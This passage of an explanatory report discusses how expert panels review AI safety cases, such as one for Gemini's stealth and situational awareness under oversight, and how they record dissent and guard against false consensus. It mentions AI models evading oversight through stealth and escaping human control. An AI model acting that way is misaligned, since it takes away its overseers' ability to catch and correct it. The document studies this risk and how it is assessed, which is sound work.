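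One objection concerned DeepMind's theory that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues replied with two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent out millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike's accident passed the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, though Knight Capital's did not.

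The reviewers rated the tests more favorably. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that Gemini didn't show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the situational awareness results the same ratings.

This kind of breakdown shows what further work would help. Suppose two reviewers both think there is an 80% chance that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and, independently, a 50% chance that it lacks the awareness. The chance that it lacks at least one is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If one reviewer is 90% sure of the theory and the other only 50%, they will put the chance that the whole argument holds at 81% and 45%. Because they disagree only about the theory, they need to find out whether a model could do severe harm without stealth; more tests of Gemini wouldn't bring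 them closer.

Some of the problems were missing definitions. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They applied the standards for a release decision, which would be harsh if the case was only research.

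Robin Bloomfield, a member of the review team, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so he may be more inclined than others to see departures from it as faults. The six reviewers also gave joint grades, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. A panel using this approach for a real decision should publish each member's rating of each step.

### How official reports record dissent

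The IPCC grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It combines the two grades into one of five levels of confidence. It also uses fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Its rules require its reports to represent differing scientific views, but readers can't tell from the grades alone who disagrees or why.

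Seeking consensus can also exclude the worst cases. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC thought the published research gave no basis for estimating them. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the IPCC should give more attention to extreme possibilities and disagreement, now that it had established a consensus on the basics.

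American intelligence estimates name the agency behind each dissent. The dissenters in the 2002 estimate on Iraq included the State Department and Air Force intelligence. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver biological weapons. Naming the Air Force gave this dissent extra weight because the Air Force knew a lot about drones.

The intelligence agencies used a different format in their 2021 public summary on the origins of Covid-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three couldn't choose between the two. The summary didn't name the agencies, but it showed readers how they were divided and how confident they were, which a majority verdict would not have done.

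The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement in prose. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but the writing team had full discretion over the text and used reviewers' comments where it thought them appropriate. One disagreement concerns loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control in ways that are extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The writers say some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

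That explanation is useful because it shows which evidence could settle the matter. But the report doesn't give the number of experts on each side. It also has a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, so readers can't tell which advisers disagreed with which passage.

A review of an AI model could borrow from all three. For each position, it could list how many reviewers hold it, how confident they are, what ties they have, which step they dispute and what evidence would change their minds. Dissenters who are willing could sign their opinions, as the hydrogen bomb advisers did in 1949.

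### What current panels on AI risk report

The panels of 2025 and 2026 appear to disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average chance of 21.5% that AI with dangerous capabilities would do catastrophic harm over five years if organisations added no further precautions against AI risks. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

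Most of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, while $100 billion of damage is enough to meet Saeri's. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is close to Saeri's figure. The two questions still differ, because Saeri's experts could also count intangible harm and the Institute's second question has a much lower threshold for deaths than Saeri's.

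A single average or median gives little information about how far apart the experts are. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5%, but this describes how precisely they know the average, and individual experts can lie far outside it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. The distinction matters to a board. If everyone on a panel gives a 50% chance of an accident, nobody knows whether it will happen, and more research may help everyone. If half give 5% and half give 95%, the average is still 50%, but someone is badly wrong, and disagreement accounts for 81% of the variation.

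Neither kind of agreement guarantees accuracy. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A single outcome can't show whether 60% was right, but a series of events occurring much earlier than forecast would show that the panel was underestimating the speed of progress. LEAP can check for this because it repeats questions. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to update their summer 2025 forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040.

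The effect of conflicts of interest on the Delphi study is unclear. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in AI, but argue that anonymous answers and pooled results limit any one person's influence. That is true of individuals, but if many panellists share an interest, its effect carries into the average and pooling makes it harder to spot. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

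### False consensus

Experts sometimes appear to agree because they have copied one another. In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions several times. Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's accuracy didn't improve. The same could happen in Delphi panels, which also show members the group's answers. Rowe and Wright found in 1996 that sharing reasons partly helps. People who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate.

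Speaking in turn is riskier. Suppose each reviewer has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. If the first two speakers agree, a sensible third reviewer may join them despite privately disagreeing, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that can reason the same way, so a unanimous panel of six may reflect the judgement of only two people. Two such people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%, so when they agree there is a 16% chance they are wrong (0.09/0.58). A chair has reason to suspect herding if the ratings bunch together between rounds and nobody can name a new fact or argument that moved them.

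Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind if the experts who object leave or never join. Suppose 12 of 20 experts approve a model and eight object. If half the objectors leave before the last round, the approval rate rises from 60% to 75%. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend looking for patterns among the people who drop out. For an AI review, the company should also publish how many experts it approached and how many refused its terms, since those who won't sign a strict confidentiality agreement may be the ones who would have objected.

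Fear is harder to detect from outside the panel. Once discussion is over, a chair could hold an anonymous vote and a named vote back to back. If three of nine reviewers object anonymously and none objects by name, new arguments can't explain the difference. The anonymous vote is the better guide to what the panel thinks, because the three may have withheld their objections in the named vote for fear of losing access or work, or just to avoid embarrassing a friend.

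### Manufactured controversy

Disagreement can be fake too. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The industry only had to keep people unsure whether cigarettes were safe, not prove them safe, and it paid scientists whose work helped.

A long list of names can have the same effect. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition that denied there was convincing evidence of a coming climate disaster. The organisers' own breakdown listed only 39 of them under climatology. The expertise of people who sign letters about AI deserves the same check, whichever side they take. A signature from a computer scientist who has never tested a frontier model is weak evidence about such a model's safeguards.

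An AI company facing an adverse review could pay experts to dispute it, and a rival could pay experts to attack a sound one. A board should be suspicious if the critics share a funder who gains from delay or release, have no record of work on the subject, or raise a new objection each time someone answers the last one. None of these signs proves bad faith. Honest critics also need funding, and the dispute over extinction from AI is real, since the sceptics and the worried group in *Roots of Disagreement* still disagreed after arguing at length.

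A company could also dismiss honest critics as fakes, so the panel needs a test that doesn't depend on motives. The panel can ask critics to name the step of the safety case they reject, give their evidence and state what would satisfy them. Adrian Kent could have passed that test in the dispute over the Brookhaven collider, because he identified an error in the reviewers' arithmetic that anyone could check. A critic who only repeats that "experts disagree" would fail. The panel should answer each specific objection in writing, even one from a paid critic, and reopen the question only when someone brings new evidence.
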